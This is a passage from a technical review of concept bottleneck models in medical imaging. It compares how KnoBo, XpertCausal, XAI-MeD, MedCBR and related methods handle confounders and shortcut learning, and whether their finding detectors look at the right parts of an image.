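| Fine-tuned transformer | 17.0% | 70.2% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 30.7% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Language-shaped network | 55.1% | 67.0% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Concepts chosen per dataset (LaBo) | 34.8% | 72.1% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Concepts with a side channel (PCBM-h) | 30.6% | 74.7% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 58.8% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The *linear probe* leaves the image network unchanged and trains only a final linear layer on the confounded images. This alone raised accuracy on X-rays with reversed confounders from 17.0% to 30.7%, probably because a model with fewer adjustable weights is less able to learn the confounder.

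The *language-shaped network* is the most informative comparison because it has the same extra information as KnoBo, but no named scores and no penalty on the signs of its weights. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the image network on the labels used to train KnoBo's detectors, so that each image's features moved closer to descriptions of the findings in that image. They then trained an ordinary linear layer on those features. The resulting model scored 55.1% on the reversed X-rays.

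On X-rays, 13.7 of the 41.8 points came with leaving the network unchanged, 24.4 with the concept labels, and only 3.7 with the bottleneck and the penalty. This division is rough because the language-shaped model also involves retraining the image network. That model scored 53.8% under the age confounder, compared with 38.8% for KnoBo. But it was six points less accurate than KnoBo on the X-ray datasets without a planted confounder, so the bottleneck's main benefit on X-rays may be preserving ordinary accuracy.

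The bottleneck appears to matter more for skin lesions, but most of the difference comes from one test. When Yang and colleagues reversed the link between hospital and diagnosis, KnoBo was right 77.5% of the time and the language-shaped network 27.9%. On the other four skin tests, KnoBo's average lead was less than four percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. Their combined score gives equal weight to accuracy on the confounded tests (averaged over both pairings) and accuracy on the datasets without a planted confounder. On X-rays, the full model scored 73.7, compared with 71.7 without the penalty and 69.9 when they replaced the trained detectors with a simpler method that measures how closely an image matches the text of a concept. The corresponding scores on skin lesions were 78.2, 78.1 and 73.4. The trained detectors therefore contributed more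 than the penalty, which barely changed the combined score for skin lesions.

Searching the medical literature contributed even less. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without any documents, the combined score was 72.9 on X-rays and 77.7 on skin lesions, each less than a point below the PubMed version. With medical textbooks, the X-ray score was 72.4, slightly lower than with no documents. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

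This result shows that the robustness doesn't depend much on PubMed. Medical knowledge may still matter, because GPT-4 had already learned a great deal of medicine in its training. Testing whether the medical meaning of the concepts matters at all would require comparing them with concepts that have none, such as random words.

Training the detectors on 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000 lowered the combined score on X-rays only from 73.7 to 72.1. Labeling the reports with GPT-4 instead of the weaker Flan-T5-XXL lowered reversed accuracy on X-rays by two points, so labeling errors are unlikely to be the main reason for KnoBo's failures.

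### The effect of a side channel

A side channel can compensate for an incomplete list of findings, but it can also let the model rely on the confounder. PCBM-h, for example, uses KnoBo's 150 concepts and adds a second predictor that works directly from the image features to correct the concepts' errors. On the confounded images, these errors include every case in which the concepts disagree with the confounder.

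PCBM-h averaged 30.6% accuracy on X-rays with the confounder reversed, compared with 58.8% for KnoBo. On each of the ten tests, its accuracy after the reversal was within 1.5 points of the linear probe's, which uses no concepts. PCBM-h still displays a list of medical findings with weights, but its diagnoses follow the confounder about as much as the linear probe's do.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the side channel, because PCBM-h also scores its concepts by matching images with text instead of using KnoBo's trained detectors. LaBo scores concepts the same way as PCBM-h but has no side channel, and it averaged only 34.8% on the reversed X-rays. This suggests that weaker detectors account for much of the gap, although LaBo isn't an exact control because it chooses its concepts separately for each confounded dataset. A cleaner experiment would add a side channel to KnoBo's detectors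 and change nothing else.

### Remedies that use no named findings

Some methods for resisting confounders do not use named findings, and Müller and Berens compared several of them. In their main medical test, a network had to detect effusions on CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Sex and disease had the same pairing in 95% of the training images but in only 5% of the reversed test images. They ran a second test on retinal scans, with drusen as the target and artificial noise as the confounder.

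*Rebalancing* repeats the exceptions during training until all four combinations of disease and confounder are equally common. *Feature disentanglement* changes the network. It splits the network's features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and trains the network to minimise

L_cls + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

L_cls is the average error in predicting the disease from z₁ and the confounder from z₂. D is a penalty that measures how strongly z₁ and z₂ depend on each other, and λ sets its weight. Müller and Berens tried several measures for D, including distance correlation and mutual information, both of which are zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent. In *adversarial training*, a second classifier learns to predict the confounder from the features, while the network learns features that make those predictions fail.

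| Method | Effusion, AUROC with sex reversed | Drusen, AUROC with noise reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On X-rays, rebalancing alone worked almost as well as the best of the more elaborate methods, but it left more of the confounder in the network. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time, compared with 54% when Müller and Berens added distance correlation. Training took three minutes with distance correlation and 52 minutes with mutual information, so using a more elaborate method can take little extra effort.

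These scores are not comparable with KnoBo's because the tasks, the performance measure and the strength of the confounding are different. It is especially important that KnoBo's training sets contain no exceptions to the link between confounder and label, so rebalancing would have no such examples to repeat. Disentanglement would fail too, because if sex and disease always coincide, any feature that predicts one also predicts the other, and the two parts can't be independent.

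The methods also require every training image to be labeled for the confounder. Müller and Berens note that a network may switch to another shortcut once one is removed. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extend the mutual-information approach to several confounders at once in *MIMM-X*, and report that this reduced reliance on them in MRI scans and chest X-rays.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, avoid labelling the confounder throughout the dataset. They first train a "specialist teacher", a network that learns from a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the large, biased dataset. They attach small classifiers to the inner layers of both networks and train the student to minimise

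L_CE + Σᵢ αᵢ · D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

L_CE is the student's usual error on the biased images. At layer i, pᵢ is the student's predicted probability for each class and qᵢ is the teacher's. D_KL measures the difference between them, and αᵢ is its weight. A shortcut often makes a network confident in its early layers, and the second term discourages that confidence wherever the teacher is still unsure.

One study tested guidance from a teacher network on pneumothorax images by planting a mark, such as a small square, in every training image of one class. When the squares in the test images no longer predicted the disease, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.53. A student network guided by a teacher trained on 20% of the data reached 0.75, about the same as a network trained without any squares. Guidance from the inner layers was necessary for this result, because matching only the teacher's final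 output gave 0.64. The method worked less well when the mark was noise spread over the whole image. The share of pneumothoraces that the student detected still differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without the noise.

Like KnoBo, the specialist teacher can handle a confounder that is perfectly paired with the class in the main training set, because it adds information from other images. Its test was easier, though, because the squares appeared equally often in both classes. A network that relied on them would score about 0.5, whereas in a reversed test it would score far lower. The teacher's images lacked the planted marks but may have contained real confounders such as chest drains, and a teacher that had learned to rely on these could pass that reliance on to the network it trained.

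*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for training a concept bottleneck to imitate an existing black-box network. It warns that if the network relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce the shortcut instead of exposing it. Because the method names its concepts automatically, a reproduced shortcut could carry a plausible medical name.

### Later tests of bottlenecks on altered images

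Yang and colleagues have published their code and the fine-tuned language-shaped networks, so other groups can repeat the comparison. Later related work supports the conclusion that a bottleneck alone does not make a model robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same type of network, using photographs of birds and other everyday subjects. Altering the images geometrically or changing what they depicted did not consistently harm the bottleneck model less than the ordinary classifier, though the bottleneck changed which alterations had the most effect. The experiments did not use medical images or reverse a confounder.

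In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained medical bottleneck models on one collection of skin images and one of white blood cells, then tested them on three outside collections. They cite KnoBo but add clinical knowledge differently, using extra labels during training to steer the model toward preferred concepts.

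There were six comparisons across two types of network. Adding clinical knowledge lowered accuracy on images from outside the original source in four comparisons and raised it in two. The largest change was on blood cells, where the added knowledge reduced one model's accuracy from 37% to 17%. That model scored above 99% on cells from its original source, with or without the added knowledge.

For example, one concept in the blood-cell images was the colour of the cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus. The cytoplasm was mostly blue in the training images and pink in one of the outside collections, because laboratories stain and photograph cells differently. A rule that links cell types to colours can therefore be correct for one laboratory and fail at another, even if it matches the textbook.

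He and colleagues propose a correction that needs only four to eight labelled images per class from the new source, and no retraining. They first record the average and the spread of each concept score for each class in the original data. A concept is suspect if its scores on the new images make that spread much larger. If this happens for more than half of the classes, they set the concept's score to zero for every new image. Otherwise, if the concept was usually present in that class in the original data, they double its score. The diagnosis layer then works as before:

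ŷ = f(m ⊙ ĉ)

Here ĉ is the list of concept scores, m lists a multiplier of 0, 1 or 2 for each concept, and ⊙ multiplies each score by its multiplier.

With four images per class, the correction raised one skin model's accuracy on the outside collection from 65.7% to 70.3% and lowered its accuracy on the original collection by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning the same model on eight images per class gave 69.7% on the outside images but lowered accuracy on the original ones by almost 14 points. On blood cells, the correction often improved accuracy much less than fine-tuning did. The correction raised accuracy to 55% for the model that had scored 37%, while fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 76%.

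## Chest X-ray diagnosis with disease rules written by radiologists

KnoBo used language models to choose its findings and to predict whether each finding's weight should be positive or negative. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) had a radiologist supply this knowledge instead. A diagnosis layer usually maps findings directly to diseases. Their model, XpertCausal, starts with a table of the findings each disease tends to produce, then works back from the findings to the disease. Medical expert systems used similar tables long before neural networks could read X-rays.

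### Expert systems that needed typed-in findings

INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, and its successor Quick Medical Reference (QMR) stored a profile for each disease in internal medicine. Each profile listed the disease's findings and gave each finding two numbers. The "evoking strength" rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the "frequency" rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. According to *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, the profiles covered 576 diseases and more than 4,000 findings, and took about 25 person-years to write.

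QMR combined these numbers with an ad hoc scoring scheme. Around 1990, researchers rebuilt the profiles as a probability model called QMR-DT. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* reports that it has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* reports that Randy Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's main developers, supplied the conversion from frequency ratings to probabilities. The model assumes that diseases occur independently, and that findings are independent once the diseases are known. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* compares QMR-DT with simpler models built from the same profiles.

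These systems could not examine patients, so a person had to make the observations and type them in. This also gave some protection against shortcuts, because a doctor would not enter "absent lung markings" merely on seeing a chest drain. In XpertCausal, a neural network makes the observations instead.

### Eleven findings and six labels

XpertCausal uses X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied data for KnoBo's chest X-ray detectors. An InceptionV3 network scores each image for 11 findings. The model then estimates the probability of six labels, five diseases and "no relevant finding". The radiologist rated each of the 66 pairs of finding and label as strongly linked, weakly linked or unlinked, and 21 pairs have a link.

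| Finding | Strong link | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | No relevant finding | – |
| Mass | Suspicious malignancy | Pleural effusion |
| Nodular disease | Suspicious malignancy | Pneumonia |
| Irregular hilum or mediastinum (the centre of the chest) | Suspicious malignancy | Cardiac failure |
| Pneumonitis | Pneumonia | – |
| Consolidation | Pneumonia | – |
| Infection | Pneumonia | – |
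| Opacities | – | Suspicious malignancy, pneumonia, cardiac failure |
| Pleural disease | Pleural effusion | The other four diseases |
| Enlarged heart | Cardiac failure | – |
| Absent lung markings | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |

Some of these findings are close to being diagnoses. "Infection" is nearly pneumonia by another name, much as KnoBo's "lung collapse" was nearly atelectasis.

### From disease to finding and back

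The formula for how diseases produce findings is called a *noisy-OR*, and QMR-DT used it too. Let y be a combination of diseases, with y_j = 1 if disease j is present. The probability that finding k is present is

P(c_k = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) · ∏ (1 − η_jk), multiplying over the diseases j that are present.

Here η_jk, the strength of the link between disease j and finding k, is the chance that the disease produces the finding. The leak λ_k is the chance that the finding appears when none of the listed diseases is present. Each disease present and the leak can produce the finding independently, so it is absent only if none of them does. The radiologist's ratings set the starting value of each η, and training then adjusts it. For unlinked pairs, η stays at zero.

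Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of the diseases from the findings:

P(y | c) = P(c | y) · P(y) / Σ P(c | y′) · P(y′), adding over every possible combination y′.

The prior P(y) is the frequency of each combination of diseases in the training data. Five diseases allow only 32 combinations, so a computer can sum over all of them. QMR-DT had 534 diseases, which allow far too many combinations to sum, so its researchers worked on simulations and bounds.

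Take one disease, pneumothorax, and one finding, absent lung markings. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, the leak is 0.05 and the link strength is 0.70. Then

P(finding | disease) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.715

P(disease | finding) = (0.10 × 0.715) / (0.10 × 0.715 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61

A finding that is certainly present therefore raises the probability of pneumothorax from 0.10 to 0.61, and one that is certainly absent lowers it to about 0.03.

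Suppose instead that the patient has no pneumothorax but has a chest drain for some other reason, and the detector has learned to score "absent lung markings" from drains. The score is the same, so the probability again rises to 0.61. In practice, the detector gives a probability for each finding rather than a yes or no, and a less confident score would change the diagnosis less.

The leak can account for some false detections, but only at the rate learned in training. If drains triggered the detector in 30% of patients without pneumothorax at a new hospital, the correct leak would be 0.30, and the finding should raise the probability of pneumothorax to only 0.23. A model with the old leak would still give 0.61.

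A noisy-OR also lets one disease account for a finding that would otherwise suggest another. Suppose two unrelated diseases each have a prior of 0.10 and a link of 0.70 to the same finding. Given the finding alone, each has a probability of 0.41. If other evidence then proves that the first disease is present, the probability of the second falls to 0.12, because the first already explains the finding. Doctors reason this way, and an ordinary weighted sum of findings can't reproduce it. But it also means that a false finding can both raise the probability of the disease it points to and lower the probability of the disease the patient has.

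### What the radiologist's table added

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with three other models. The first uses the same formulas but learns all 66 links from the data, starting from equal values. The second is XpertXAI, the team's earlier concept bottleneck model, which feeds the findings into a decision tree (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*). The third is an InceptionV3 network that predicts the label directly from the image. In the table, F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and calibration error is the typical gap between a predicted probability and the observed frequency.

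| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same formulas, learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI, decision tree | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Image-only network | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The first three models share one concept detector, so they differ only in how they use the scores for findings to make a diagnosis. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the diagnosis layer, but it can't show whether medical knowledge improved the detection of findings.

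Without the radiologist's table, the model learned a link of 0.46 between pneumothorax and "unremarkable", which makes no medical sense. The wording of reports might explain this, since a radiologist can describe the heart as unremarkable in the same report that describes a collapsed lung. By forbidding the link, the table protects the step between finding and diagnosis from this quirk of the dataset.

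It is less clear why the radiologist's table also improved AUROC by 0.034. The unrestricted model could have learned the same table, and about 32,000 training images should be plenty for fitting 66 links. Its lower score may have more to do with where its training started. Rafferty and colleagues report one score per model, with no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so chance may also have contributed.

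The benefit of modelling diseases as causes is uncertain too. The learned-links model beat XpertXAI by 0.027 in AUROC but by only 0.004 in F1. A decision tree sorts patients into a limited number of groups and gives everyone in a group the same score, which can lower AUROC without making the yes-or-no decisions much worse. A weighted sum restricted to the radiologist's 21 links would have been a useful control because it keeps the expert knowledge but drops the causal direction.

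The study also compares each model's links with the radiologist's ratings. XpertCausal's links averaged 0.73 for strong pairs, 0.10 for weak pairs and zero for unlinked pairs, but the ratings set the starting values and the zeros were built in. The learned model's links averaged 0.58, 0.31 and 0.09. These averages are better evidence for the radiologist's ratings, because the model learned the same order from the data alone.

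### A weak baseline

XpertCausal's AUROC is 0.114 higher than the image-only network's, and XpertXAI's is higher by nearly half that amount. Some of the 0.114 gap probably reflects weak performance by the image-only baseline. The same type of network, trained to detect findings, reached an AUROC of 0.84 for pleural disease, 0.87 for an enlarged heart and 0.91 for "unremarkable". These findings are closely related to three of the six labels, so a well-trained network should be able to average more than 0.683 on the labels. The paper describes in detail how the concept detector was trained, including extra weight for rare findings, but not how the baseline was trained.

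In Rafferty and colleagues' earlier study, an InceptionV3 network had an F1 of 0.74 across six classes, compared with 0.61 here. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team used larger images in the earlier study (512 pixels across instead of 299) and a somewhat different set of labels. Still, this kind of network can probably do better than it did here, so the comparison with the image-only network is poor evidence that predicting findings first improves accuracy.

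### Findings and diagnoses from the same reports

A program, not a radiologist, labelled the images for this study. It searched each written report for phrases from a radiologist's lists, allowed for negations such as "no effusion", and recorded which of the 11 findings and six labels the report mentioned. Rafferty and colleagues used this method because the labels that come with MIMIC-CXR are known to be noisy.

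Findings and diagnoses therefore share errors. If a radiologist writes "likely pneumonia", those words could produce both the label "pneumonia" and the finding "infection", whether or not the image shows either. The link between them would then partly reflect how radiologists write. Report-based labels also omit anything the radiologist saw but thought too obvious to mention.

The same problem affects the test of explanations. XpertCausal ranks findings by how much each one favours the predicted disease. In the worked example, this score is ln(0.715 / 0.05), or about 2.7. For one patient whose report mentioned a "hilar mass", XpertCausal ranked "mass" and "irregular hilum or mediastinum" highest, which matched the report, while XpertXAI listed "mass" and "opacities". Across the test set, XpertCausal's first few findings matched the reports more often than those of the other models. A match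 shows that the explanation resembles what the radiologist wrote. No radiologist has yet rated these explanations, although Rafferty and colleagues plan such a study.

The detectors varied in performance, with the lowest AUROCs for consolidation (0.72) and an irregular hilum or mediastinum (0.73). Consolidation is one of the main signs of pneumonia, and the table links the two strongly regardless of how well the consolidation detector performs.

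### No confounded or external test

All the results come from a random tenth of the study's own 40,083 images. Rafferty and colleagues did not test how a change in a confounder affects the results, and they leave evaluation on external datasets to future work.

The study removed one confounder, patient position, by including only films taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand. Without front-to-back films, the model can't have learned from the difference between the two views, but nobody knows how it performs on the sickest patients. Chest drains remain a possible shortcut, and the study doesn't report separate results for films with and without them.

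The test set may also be easier than the cases a hospital normally sees. Before dividing the data, Rafferty and colleagues removed some of the healthy cases with a method that tends to discard examples close to another class. They kept one image per examination to stop information leaking between the training and test sets. But a patient can have several examinations, and they don't state that they kept all of a patient's examinations in the same set.

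Removing some of the healthy cases also raises the priors. If pneumothorax affected 3% of a hospital's patients instead of 10%, the finding in the worked example should give a probability of 0.31, not 0.61. The very low calibration error therefore applies only to this mix of patients. An advantage of a noisy-OR model is that a hospital could replace the prior with its own figure without retraining.

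### XAI-MeD and tests at other centres

Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) tested XAI-MeD, a rule-based system, on images from other sources. XAI-MeD has two kinds of expert, a neural network that reads the image directly and a "knowledge" branch that uses named clinical features. A decision tree determines which expert handles which cases.

The tree for grading diabetic retinopathy contains ten classifiers, one neural and one knowledge-based for each of the five grades. The knowledge-based ones use features such as haemorrhages and exudates, which a separate lesion detector finds in the photograph. The paper presents expert knowledge as logical rules, each computed as a weighted sum of how well its conditions are met, with weights fitted to data. For retinopathy, the knowledge-based classifiers are themselves trained models, and the expert mainly chooses the features, as in IDx-DR.

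To choose the classifier for each branch of the tree, the method calculates an "entropy imbalance gain". It measures how closely each case sits to others of its own class, and computes the entropy θ_r of those densities for each class r. The imbalance is the largest θ_r minus the average:

η = max θ_r − mean θ_r

gain(M) = η for the raw data − η for classifier M's representation

A high gain means the classifier represents rare and common classes more evenly. The measure doesn't distinguish representations based on lesions from those based on camera style, so it doesn't help avoid choosing a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

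Urooj and colleagues trained the system on three of four public collections of retinal photographs and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each collection had been left out once. The table gives accuracy on the collection left out.

| Collection left out | Neural branch | Knowledge branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 50.1% | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| EyePACS | 69.4% | 68.5% | 74.8% |
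| Messidor | 58.1% | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| Messidor-2 | 67.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

The combined system averaged 68.0%, nearly seven points more than the neural branch and 2.4 points more than the best competing method. But on APTOS, the knowledge branch alone was 7.6 points more accurate than the combination. The tree's first step is a neural classifier that decides from the whole image whether the patient has any retinopathy. This classifier is a side channel, and it may have harmed the result on APTOS.

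Named lesions helped much more when the training images came from only one collection. When that collection was Messidor-2, average accuracy on the other collections was 41.1% for the neural branch, 65.2% for the knowledge branch and 65.5% for the combination. This is some of the better evidence that features defined by doctors still work at a different hospital. But the lesion detector was also trained on additional hand-marked images, which could explain part of the advantage. Plain accuracy can also look good in collections where many of the patients are healthy, even if a model misses disease.

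The system's other task was to locate where seizures begin, using brain scans of patients with epilepsy. Accuracy was 84.6% at the first hospital and, without retraining, 87.5% at a second, even though the neural branch became worse at recognising noise (from 80% to 70%). The knowledge branch used only four features, such as the number of active clusters in a scan.

Urooj and colleagues announce four tasks in their abstract but give results for only two. In one comparison, they describe 66.6%, 66.4% and 72.8% as average accuracies, but their table shows that these are the figures for EyePACS alone. The averages over all three test collections are about 54%, 57% and 59%. None of the tests reverses a confounder.

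### Guidelines in a vision-language model

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) starts from whole guideline texts instead of a table. Its system, MedCBR, classifies breast lesions as benign or malignant. The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the guideline, BI-RADS, which is the standard scheme for describing breast findings and rating how suspicious they are.

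The guideline enters at two points. During training, a vision-language model receives each image with its true findings, its diagnosis and the guideline, and writes a report. The image network then learns to match images with these reports. After training, a second language model receives the guideline and the finished predictions and writes an explanation. If h stands for the image features and G for the guideline, the system computes

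diagnosis ŷ = q(h), findings ĉ = g(h), explanation = R(ŷ, ĉ, G)

MedCBR predicts the diagnosis from h, not from ĉ, so it is not a bottleneck, and its diagnosis would be the same if every finding were wrong. When generating the explanation, the language model is also prompted to assume that the diagnosis is correct.

Harmanani and colleagues also tested versions with a true bottleneck. All the figures are AUROCs.

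| Version | Ultrasound | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only network | 0.935 | 0.824 |
| Bottleneck | 0.918 | 0.818 |
| Bottleneck, guideline reports | 0.920 | 0.831 |
| Findings and diagnosis side by side | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| Side by side, guideline reports (MedCBR) | 0.942 | 0.840 |

The guideline reports added between 0.002 and 0.013. MedCBR's lead over the image-only network is small compared with the variation between that network's runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.012 on ultrasound and 0.025 on mammography. The study's "external validation" uses photographs of birds, so it provides no evidence of how the model would perform at another hospital. The researchers cropped every medical image to the lesion, which removes rulers and text elsewhere in the image but requires someone to mark the lesion first.

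A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 cases, and the ratings show that a model could explain findings fluently using a guideline and still misread the images. Qwen2.5VL-7B, a general-purpose model that received the ultrasound image and the guideline, scored 100% for interpreting findings correctly and 100% for combining them, but it detected only 30% of the cancers and classified every benign lesion as malignant. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, had similarly high ratings and detected 35% of the cancers. MedCBR's explanations scored slightly lower on ultrasound, at 95% and 98%, but it detected 82.5% of the cancers and correctly classified 94% of the benign lesions.

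On bird photographs, MedCBR's language model sometimes flagged contradictions between the predicted features and the field guide. A similar warning could be useful in medicine when a detector produces an implausible set of findings, but it would not catch a detector that relied on a shortcut and still produced a plausible set.

### Rules from patient records and rules learned from data

In other systems the rules don't act on image findings at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymAD*, had a language model write rules about Alzheimer's disease from medical literature. A network first scores a brain scan, and the rules then raise or lower that score using the patient's records. The rule for age, for example, adds

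α · σ((age − T₁) / τ) + β · max(0, age − T₂)

so that risk rises smoothly around age T₁ and faster after T₂, with training setting all the values except the form of the rule. One woman of 86 moved from "normal" to "Alzheimer's" this way, after 15 rules had applied. On a research collection of 3,088 people, the rules raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.6%, while AUROC went from 0.934 to 0.926. They place no limit on what the network uses in the scan. The comparison networks had no access to patient records, so the improvement could come from the additional data, with or without rules.

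In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to learn rules, which are logical combinations of skin findings that separate the diagnoses. The algorithm keeps the rules that apply to each training image and removes their redundant parts. A vision-language model then learns to write the resulting short chains of findings, which use about six findings per patient instead of 28 or 32. On one collection, the model was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an image-only network. Correcting an average of 2.3 findings per case in 73 misdiagnosed cases raised its accuracy to 85.8%.

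Dermatology experts could often reach the right diagnosis from NeRD's text alone. They didn't see the images, so this tests only the step from finding to diagnosis. The rules also come from the same data as the rest of NeRD, and could include a link as odd as the one between pneumothorax and "unremarkable". NeRD has not been tested on outside images or with a reversed confounder.

A white paper in *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews many more systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, and calls for standard benchmarks for comparing them. One of these systems, SimpleMind, uses knowledge to guide image analysis when checking the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Its knowledge base describes where a tube should lie relative to the surrounding anatomy, and the software uses those spatial relationships to work out the area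 in which a neural network then looks for the tube.

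## Finding detectors that use the wrong part of the image

Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, so a detector labelled "cardiomegaly" should respond to the heart. But concept bottleneck models are usually trained without information about where the heart is, so the detector can learn to use other parts of the X-ray.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models on the same bird photographs and knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, and drew saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the legs with all three saliency methods they used. Independent training did no better than joint training.

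The labels may partly explain this, because every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, even when the legs are hidden. In those photographs, a detector can get the leg labels right only by using the rest of the bird.

Margeloiu and colleagues used a test on the knee X-rays that needs no saliency map. They trained models with only one of the ten findings as a concept. When the diagnosis layer received the recorded score for that finding, its error was 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the finding. When a jointly trained model predicted the finding from the image, the error was 0.44 to 0.50, so its single score must have contained information about the grade that the recorded score did not. Sequential and independent models had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those for the recorded scores.

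### Changing pixels outside the named region

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed parts of images and measured the effect on the concept scores. Their first measure looks for the most damaging change outside a concept's own region:

(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

Here k is the number of concepts and gⱼ is the score for concept j. The altered image x′ must match x inside the region for j, but can differ anywhere else. A result of 0 means that changes outside the region don't affect any score, and 1 means that they can reverse every score.

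The first experiment used artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position gave no information about the others. Every detector reached perfect accuracy, but changes elsewhere in the image could still move the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks.

Adversarial changes are unlikely in practice, so Raman and colleagues also tried blacking out a region of the image. The table gives the average change in a concept's score.

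| Images | Concept's own region blacked out | Another concept's region blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The detectors responded mainly to the right position in the images of artificial shapes, although an adversarial change elsewhere in the image could reverse their scores. In the bird images, the scores were almost the same whichever region was missing. For example, blacking out the tail barely changed the score for "tail colour", because the network could predict the colour from the head and body.

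Raman and colleagues recommend two newer kinds of bottleneck model, partly because they reduced the first measure on the shapes from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. In the blackout test, however, both were worse than the standard model at distinguishing the relevant shape from an irrelevant one. One model's scores changed by 0.380 when the relevant shape was missing and by 0.355 when another shape was. The other model's scores changed by 0.384 and 0.329.

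### Playing cards and chest X-rays

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) suspected that the problem was the bird labels rather than the bottleneck design. They generated images of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the hand they made in Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush.

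They made three sets of 10,000 images. For the first, they drew cards at random from all 52. For the second, they balanced the number of each kind of hand, which made some cards appear together more often. For the third, they used only 11 cards and gave each kind of hand the same three cards every time, so a straight flush was always the two, three and four of hearts.

Furby and colleagues traced a detector's score back through the network to find which pixels the detector used, giving each pixel a positive or negative relevance. They calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card named by the concept. An even spread would give about 33%. The share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts in the first two sets. It was between 30% and 40% in an ordinary network trained without card labels.

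The detectors trained on fixed hands mostly used the wrong cards, although their average accuracy was at least 99.98%, slightly higher than in the other sets. A detector for the two of hearts can use the four of hearts instead and always be right, because the two cards always appear together. The detectors for the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands, did use the right card. Appearing in two hands was not always enough, though, because the four of diamonds also did and its detector did not learn to use the right card.

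The detector for the five of clubs also had a high share, but this is less reassuring because the detectors for the other cards in its hand, the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts, used the five of clubs too. All three apparently relied on the same cue, which happened to be correct only for the five of clubs.

Furby and colleagues then trained models on CheXpert, using 13 labelled observations, including cardiomegaly, as concepts. Two radiologists had outlined the visible findings on a set of test images. Even for the best concept, an average of just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. In one example, the relevance for cardiomegaly fell on part of the heart. The relevance for "support devices" fell entirely outside the outlined device, and the model also did not report a device.

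It is hard to say how bad 40% is, partly because the share is not adjusted for the size of the outline. If relevance were spread evenly, a large outline would contain much more of it than a small one. The share of negative relevance inside the outlines was almost the same as the positive share, so the maps do not show that the outlined areas specifically raised the scores. The 40% also can't be compared directly with the 70% to 80% for playing cards, because Furby and colleagues used a different saliency method and measured relevance over the whole X-ray.

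A second experiment on CheXpert is easier to interpret. Furby and colleagues made versions of the dataset in which the same three, four or five findings always appeared together. The maps for all the findings in an image then highlighted nearly the same area. As a result, the share inside the outline fell for consolidation and atelectasis but rose for lung opacity, probably because that area overlapped with the opacity.

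### Why disease makes this hard to avoid

Suppose that findings a and b are either both present or both absent in every training image. The error that training minimises for the detector of a is

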